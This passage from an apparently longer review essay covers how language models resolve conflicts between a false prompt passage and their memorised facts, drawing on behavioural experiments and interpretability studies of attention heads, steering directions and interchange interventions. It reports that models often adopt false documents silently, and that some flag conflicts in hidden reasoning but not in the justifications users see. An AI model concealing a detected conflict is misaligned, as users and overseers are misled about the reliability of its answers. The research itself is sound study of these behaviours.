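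A stronger passage would distinguish these two cases. If the passage added 8, subtracting 3 would leave 5, whereas blocking three quarters would leave 2. The result would still show only whether the instruction subtracts from the passage's influence or scales it down, and a single process could do either. The test would also need the probabilities, not just the percentages of correct answers.

In the fourth task, when the passage contained a plausible conflict, models had to select both the passage's answer and their own to score. None of the five open models did so in more than 2.1% of cases. But the prompt told them to use both sources to choose the best answer, and to choose several only if more than one was correct. A model that had settled on one answer had little reason to list two, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models couldn't represent both.

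### Whether models disclose the conflict

A model may also report a conflict between a document and its own memory without being asked. Luo and colleagues tested how often this happens with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, using only questions that all five models answered reliably without a document. In the first experiment, the models read a false passage, wrote two to four sentences of justification and then chose an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the justification pointed out a conflict with the passage's main claim.

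Only about a third of the replies warned about the passage. On most sets of questions, the models chose the passage's false answer more than half the time. The exception was FaithEval, whose false claims are more blatant. The models chose the false answer most often on the psychology questions, where they also gave the fewest warnings.

The second experiment used realistic tasks based on 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. In one task, a document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a patient with a stab wound to the chest, and the user asked for help adding this advice either to personal study notes or to a hospital's trauma protocol. The models gave warnings about equally often in high-stakes and low-stakes tasks. Plausibility mattered much more. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, whose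 errors a user is also least likely to notice.

Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which a model gives the document's false answer without mentioning a conflict, from flagged adoption, in which it mentions the conflict but gives the false answer anyway. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. It shows that detecting a conflict does not always lead a model to answer from memory.

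A model that doesn't mention a conflict may still have detected it. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen pointed out conflicts substantially more often in their written reasoning than in the justifications that users see, while Claude did the reverse. A warning also doesn't prove that a conflict is real, since the models occasionally gave one when the document was correct.

In the first experiment, models were much more likely to keep the memory answer when their replies flagged a conflict. Each model wrote its justification before its answer, so the warning was already part of the text from which it produced the answer. The warning may have made the memory answer more likely, or strong memory may have led to both, so the pattern doesn't establish that noticing the conflict protected the model. To find out, researchers could save the justifications, add or delete the warning, and measure the context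 share immediately afterwards. If memory alone were responsible, this edit would make little difference.

Even a detailed explanation from a model may not identify what decided its answer. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document, if removed, would change its decision the most, then checked by removing each document in turn. The model chose the right document on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model's answers contained some information, but not much. On some questions, several documents may have had almost equal effects, which would make the most influential one hard to identify.

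Using a model as judge is another source of error. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 50 answers against a supplied answer key, it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. It once rejected an answer that matched the key, because the explanation recommended putting motor oil on a sore tooth. A judge that uses its own knowledge could also misread warnings about false documents, so disclosure rates need some human checking.

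### A test for a single fact

Anyone who can run an open model and read its probabilities could combine these ideas. They would first choose a fact the model knows well, such as the capital of Poland, and measure the probabilities of London and Warsaw with no false statement in the prompt. They would then build the series of prompts proposed earlier, each eight sentences long, replacing neutral sentences one at a time with reports that London is the capital.

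Every prompt ends with one of three questions: "What is the capital of Poland?", "According to the text above, what is the capital of Poland?" or "In reality, what is the capital of Poland?" With five orders of the reports, this takes about 120 short prompts. For each one, the experimenter records the context share, the log-odds and the combined probability of the two answers.

Suppose London's share after one report is 0.50 on the plain question, 0.98 when the question asks about the text and 0.02 when it asks about reality. The table shows the shares that the rival accounts predict after several more reports, if the extra reports either add 2 to the log-odds from the context or raise the weight on copying to 0.90. The predictions for the two mixtures assume that the question about the text measures the copying part and the question about reality measures the recalling part.

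| Account | Plain question | According to the text | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 0.88 | nearly 1 | 0.13 |
| Mixture with equal, fixed weights | at most 0.51 | 0.98 or more | 0.02 |
| Mixture with a weight that can move | 0.88 | 0.98 or more | 0.02 |
| Single learned function | any value | any value | any value |

A share on the plain question that stays near 0.50 as evidence accumulates favours the fixed mixture. If the share rises to 0.88, the question about reality becomes the most informative. Under the sum, the extra reports should raise the log-odds by the same amount for all three questions, whereas under the mixture with a moving weight, they should not change the answer about reality. A single learned function can fit either result, so results for one fact can't rule it out.

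When asked about the real world, a model may reasonably give London a higher probability after reading eight reports that London is the capital, because those reports are evidence. The experimenter should therefore repeat the series with the reports presented as excerpts from a novel. Fictional reports give the model no good reason to change its answer about reality, so if London's probability still rises, the text is influencing an answer that should come from memory alone.

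The last step uses the matched comparison from the coin experiments. The experimenter invents a country and writes a prompt in which one sentence gives its capital as London and another as Warsaw, then adjusts the wording until London's share is 0.50. London now has the same share in this prompt as in the one about Poland, but only the Poland prompt involves a stored fact. If the model simply sums its evidence, adding equivalent reports in favour of London should raise London's log-odds equally in both prompts. If the log-odds rise less in the Poland prompt, and the same happens with many other well-known facts, memory is making the answer harder to change, which the original share of 0.50 did not show.

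## What changing the model's internal activity reveals

Halving the context's contribution to the log-odds would show whether an even split between context and memory comes from strong opposing contributions, weak ones or none. Researchers would have to find that contribution inside the network and change it while the model runs.

The structure of language models makes this easier. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks process the information already there. The final total at the last position is the vector h from which the model computes its logits. Apart from a final rescaling, the log-odds of London over Warsaw are therefore a sum with one term for each component:

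log-odds = Σᵢ hᵢ · [w(London) − w(Warsaw)]

Here hᵢ is what component i adds, and w(London) and w(Warsaw) are the two words' output vectors. A head with a positive term directly raises London's score relative to Warsaw's, and a head with a negative term lowers it.

Such a sum exists for any prompt and any two words, including "heads" and "tails" in the earlier coin example. Opposite signs are therefore poor evidence that one process reads the prompt and another recalls facts. Changing a component and observing how the model's answers change is a better test.

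### A head that supplies capitals

This work on knowledge conflicts began with Yu and colleagues in 2023. They calculated the terms for all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b on 200 capital prompts, half of which the model had answered from context and half from memory. They selected one head that consistently favoured the memory answer and one that favoured the context answer, and multiplied the output of each by various constants.

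Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 had the largest effect. Across all 62,992 prompts, the rate of context answers rose from 26% to 86%, and the rate of memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% instead of 86%.) Pushing the model towards memory was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised the rate of memory answers only to 50%.

Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its effect as well as removing its normal contribution. Suppose the head normally adds 3 to Warsaw's lead. Multiplying its output by 0 removes those 3 units, but multiplying by −0.7 also adds 2.1 in London's favour, for a total shift of 5.1. Some of the rise to 86% may therefore come from a push against Warsaw that the unedited model never produces. A multiplier of 0 gives a better estimate of the head's normal contribution.

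The head does seem to carry stored facts, but it is better described as a source of geographical knowledge than as a general memory process. Reversing it removed the influence of a country's frequency in the training data, so the model gave context answers about as often for common countries as for rare ones. However, the head mostly promoted geographical words, and the same change failed on CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects. There, context and memory answers both became less common, replaced by replies that matched neither.

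### Heads that change sides

As mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that two of four leading heads changed sides between two types of conflict. They had switched off heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, first with a single false sentence in the prompt and then with a fluent false passage. Switching off one head raised the average probability of the context answer by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. (The paper calls the four leading heads "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context answer must have been favouring memory. The reversal is the same under either label.)

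The heads also affected one another. With a false passage in the prompt, the memory answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the single head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them separately had helped. If the heads contributed independently, removing ten should have worked better than removing three. Li and colleagues suggest that each head responds to the output of earlier heads, so removing one changes what the others do.

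They also prove that a single head can both copy and recall. In their simplified two-layer model, a head in the second layer can attend to a word it should copy from the prompt or to a subject, such as Poland, whose associated fact it has stored. When a prompt contains both, the model gives the copied answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the copied word and the subject, respectively, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. If C₁ is 2 and the other three are 1, copying outweighs recall, 7.4 to 2.7. If training on the fact then raises C₄ to 3, recall outweighs copying, 8.2 to 7.4. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a head under simplified conditions.

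Copying and recall do conflict in this small model, but switching off the head would disable both. The two calculations may still be distinct, just as two programs can run on one chip. To show that they are, researchers would need a change that affects one but not the other, wherever in the network each takes place.

Results from JuICE, Li and colleagues' method for controlling the balance between context and memory, also indicate that a fact can remain available inside a model that almost never gives it as an answer. JuICE runs the model once to save the outputs of a few selected heads, then adds scaled copies of those outputs during a second run. When the context was a fluent false passage, Gemma-2b gave the true answer in only 0.2% of cases on average across six kinds of fact. JuICE raised this to 73%, close to the 78% the model achieved without any false statement.

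### What a model represents and what it uses

The model might contain a signal that selects between context and memory. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained three models to follow instructions such as "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". In one layer of each model, they found a single direction (a pattern of activity whose strength can vary) that controlled whether the model followed the context or its memory. The same direction also worked in related models without this training, on prompts that contained no such instruction. This resembles the adjustable weight in a mixture more than two competing answers.

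However, being able to control a model through a direction doesn't show that the model normally makes its choice that way. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Researchers can decode information if they can read it from the model's activity.
- They can steer with it if adding more of it changes the answer.
- The unedited model uses it if naturally occurring differences in it affect the answer.

A model's internal activity can reflect how it splits probability between context and memory without causing that split, in which case changing the activity won't change the split. When changing the activity does shift probability towards context or memory, this shows that the activity can affect the split, but not that the model normally uses it to set the split.

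Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested these claims by varying how authoritative a false statement sounded. The grass was "definitely purple" in one prompt and purple according to "an unverified rumor" in another. The model then completed "The grass is", and the researchers compared the logits of 12 colours. Qwen2.5-7B chose purple or its equivalent about 90% of the time with high authority and 14% with low authority, though the false statement and the stored fact were the same in both cases.

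The researchers computed a direction for authority by subtracting the model's average activity on low-authority prompts from its average on high-authority ones. The claims in these prompts were true, so context and memory agreed. Adding four times this difference to the model's activity on low-authority conflict prompts raised the context rate from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference on high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. The direction can therefore steer the model, but the changes to its activity were several times larger than the natural difference between the prompts.

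The stricter test was an interchange intervention, which copies part of a model's activity from one prompt's run into another's. Shih and colleagues measured how strongly the authority direction was present in each prompt of a matched pair, then swapped only those two values and left the rest of the activity alone. They repeated the swap at eight layers. Their score, gap closure, is

[(rise in the low-authority context rate) + (fall in the high-authority context rate)] / (original difference between the rates)

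The swap closed 68% of the gap between the high-authority and low-authority rates in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swaps along random directions closed almost none of it. For example, a swap that raised the low-authority rate from 14% to 40% and lowered the high-authority rate from 90% to 64% would shrink the gap from 76 points to 24, closing 68% of it.

The paper's abstract says the swaps reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of authority, which could make each swap's effect seem larger than it was. These percentages combine two changes, so a swap that fully reversed the effect would score 200%. On average, changing one prompt reproduced about 34% of the effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

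The evidence that the direction is specific to authority is also strongest for Qwen, where its effect was about seven times that of the best control direction. In Llama, one type of control had nearly as large an effect. Adding a second direction in Qwen roughly doubled the effect on the answers, but this is not better evidence about authority, because directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 trials.

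### Moving a direction to another task

Shih and colleagues then asked Qwen what objects were made of, again with high- and low-authority claims. They tested the direction learned from each task on both tasks, always swapping values taken from the task being tested.

| Task being tested | Gap closed with its own direction | Gap closed with the other task's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 21% |
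| Materials | 57% | 9% |

(The figure of 74% for colours comes from a separate run from the 68% above.)

The values themselves transferred better. Copying values from colour prompts into material prompts along the materials direction closed the gap by 68%, compared with 8% for a control that broke the link between the values and authority. But using the average value for high or low authority worked about as well as using values from individual prompts. The values may therefore encode little more than whether authority was high or low, and the model may need a different direction to use them in each task.

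Facts about American states and about countries gave the clearest case of information that researchers could decode but not use to change the answer. A direction learned on one set of facts distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on the other, but swapping values along it had very little effect at any layer. The maximum score was 0.014 when transferring one way and 0.038 the other way. Swaps at several layers might have worked, since this test changed only one layer at a time and single-layer swaps had also been weaker in the colour task.

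In a test on the same facts that involved no swapping, adding redundant sentences, such as statements that each place is itself, to the prompt cut the difference in context rates between high and low authority from 45 points to 12 for one set and from 49 to about 7 for the other. The authority signal remained about 90% as strong, so the model could represent the claim's authority nearly as clearly as before while its answers depended on it much less.

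These results make a low context share harder to interpret, because the model may have a firm memory of the fact or may have treated the claim as a rumour. Finding the word "rumour" reflected in the model's activity would not show which explanation is right.

### Whether a belief curve matches the causal evidence

The belief-updating formula from Bigelow and colleagues describes how log-odds rise as evidence accumulates. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) combined a similar formula with interventions. They arranged 16 unrelated words in a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was a neighbor of the previous one in the arrangement. Some prompts mixed sequences from both arrangements. To predict the next word, the model could infer the whole arrangement or copy word pairs it had already seen.

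Their version converts the formula's log-odds into a share, which sets how far the model's accuracy has risen from its initial level toward its final one. The fitted starting log-odds were lower for the grid, which has 24 links, than for the ring, which has 16. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a bias against the more complex arrangement. But in one of the fits, a parameter reached the limit of its permitted range, so the estimated size of this bias is unreliable.

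The interventions used pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one based on the grid and the other on the ring. Copying all the activity at the last position from one run to the other moved the preference between the two arrangements 60% of the way when done after layer 16, 86% after layer 26 and 99% after layer 30.

The results from earlier layers are better evidence of where the preference forms than the last figure is. The model has 32 layers, so by layer 30 the activity at the last position nearly determines the output, and copying it largely copies a finished prediction. The earlier-layer results are broadly consistent with Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that 31 models clearly separated the context and memory answers only in the second half of the network.

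Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that transferring activity from layer 30 of a donor run made the model favour links that the receiving prompt had never shown. They take this as evidence against the idea that the model only copies word pairs. But the donor prompt was 1,400 tokens long and had probably shown nearly all of its own links. The model could therefore have copied word pairs during the donor run, and the intervention would then have transferred the result.

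Steering had a weaker effect, moving the preference 45% of the way at the highest strength, while control directions had almost none. The researchers conclude that the model infers the arrangement and copies word pairs in parallel. That is plausible, but the interventions don't test the fitted curve. A direct test would apply the same steering after different amounts of evidence and check whether it always adds the same amount to the log-odds. Both arrangements also came from the prompt, so neither was an answer from memory.

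### Prompts that separate the mechanisms

*Belief or Circuitry?* illustrates a general problem with interchange interventions, which can't distinguish between mechanisms that would all lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, avoided this problem by building pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer.

The researchers copied the activity at the last position of a donor prompt into a receiving prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The receiving prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

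| What the copied activity specifies | Answer in the receiving prompt |
|---|---|
| The second clause | jam |
| The person named Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

In lists of 20 clauses, the clause's position was the main influence on answers near the beginning and end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used a similar combination of all three.

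The pointer was hard to tell apart from a finished answer because copying either would make the model answer "pie". So Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor's answer to "cod", which didn't appear in the receiving prompt. The model answered "cod" when they copied the activity one layer later, but not when they copied it at the original layer. The earlier activity apparently indicated where to find the answer, while the later activity contained the answer itself.

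They then predicted the model's probabilities by adding three terms to each answer's logit, one for each mechanism. In Gemma-2-2b, the predicted and real distributions had an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Using only the position gave 0.44, which is worse than assuming that all answers were equally likely. As with Bigelow and colleagues' curve, the test used averages over many prompts, so the fit may be worse for individual prompts. The mechanisms also sometimes strengthened or weakened each other, which a simple sum doesn't capture.

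All three mechanisms retrieve information from the prompt, so the study can't show how a model chooses between London in the prompt and Warsaw in memory, but the same design could. Suppose the receiving prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and tells the model to follow the text, while the donor prompt states that the capital of France is Cairo and tells the model to ignore the text. If researchers then copied activity from the donor prompt to the receiving prompt, the model's answer would show what information that activity contained.

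| Answer about Poland | What the copied activity probably carried |
|---|---|
| London | nothing that decides the answer |
| Warsaw | the choice to rely on memory |
| Paris | the answer recalled in the donor run |
| Cairo | the answer read in the donor run |

Minder and colleagues varied these elements in separate pairs of prompts. Varying them together would let a single copy distinguish a signal that selects the source from an answer the model has already retrieved. An even split between London and Warsaw would mean that the copy had moved the choice only part of the way.

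### How strong a claim of competition the evidence allows

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, made an early case that copying and recall compete inside the model. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and found some attention heads that favoured the copied answer, Google, and others that favoured the remembered one, Apple. The best evidence that copying and recall contribute separately comes from Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They shuffled part of the model's internal activity between positions in the prompt, to disrupt it. This part has almost no direct effect on the logits.

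In Qwen3-8B, the shuffle cut the share of edited Natural Questions passages on which the context answer beat the memory answer from 88% to 22%. Accuracy on factual questions asked without a passage fell by no more than two points. Shuffling a different part of the activity, chosen to do equal damage to general text prediction, lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 14 to 17 points, but the context answer still beat the memory answer on 81% of the edited passages.

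So in at least one model, using the context and recalling facts depend on partly different activity. This counts as evidence for more than one system under Ashby and Bamber's definition, because each change mainly affected one ability. But the recall test used yes-or-no questions, so the two tests also differed in format. The effects were also much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate of the context answer fell only from 83% to 65%.

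At most, these experiments show that in some models context and memory make partly separable contributions, which can favour different answers, and that changing either contribution can change which answer is more probable. It is reasonable to call this competition. But opposing contributions to a sum don't have to come from rival processes, and several results count against the claim that these do.

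Ortu and colleagues found that the heads favouring the true answer mostly worked by lowering the false word's logit, not by raising the true one's. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested what these heads were suppressing. Multiplying their attention to the false word by ten raised GPT-2's rate of true answers from 4% to 53%. When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt instead, strengthening the same heads made the model less likely to give it, and the rate of true answers fell below 70%. The heads were evidently suppressing repetition of whatever the prompt stated, which helped the memory answer in a conflict even though the heads weren't recalling anything.

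Kuleshova and colleagues also tracked a plausible third answer that appeared in neither the passage nor the model's memory, as in the earlier comparison with Kraków. When they disrupted the use of context, the memory answer and this third answer gained probability in almost equal proportion. This suggests that the context answer had been crowding out the others without weakening the model's support for its memory answer in particular.

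*Context Copying Modulation* reports the effect of switching off 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 that mainly affect how widely the model spreads its probability. Of the replies that had matched neither answer, 2.5% changed to the context answer, compared with 0.4% of replies that had given the memory answer. The share of context answers can therefore rise while the share of memory answers barely falls.

Opposing signals also occur when the prompt contains no false statement. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces conflicts between two memorised facts to a few attention heads in the final layers, and tentatively suggests that the answer depends on which fact the prompt activates more strongly. Some of the activity that looks like a conflict between context and memory may therefore be how a model chooses between any two answers, whatever their source.
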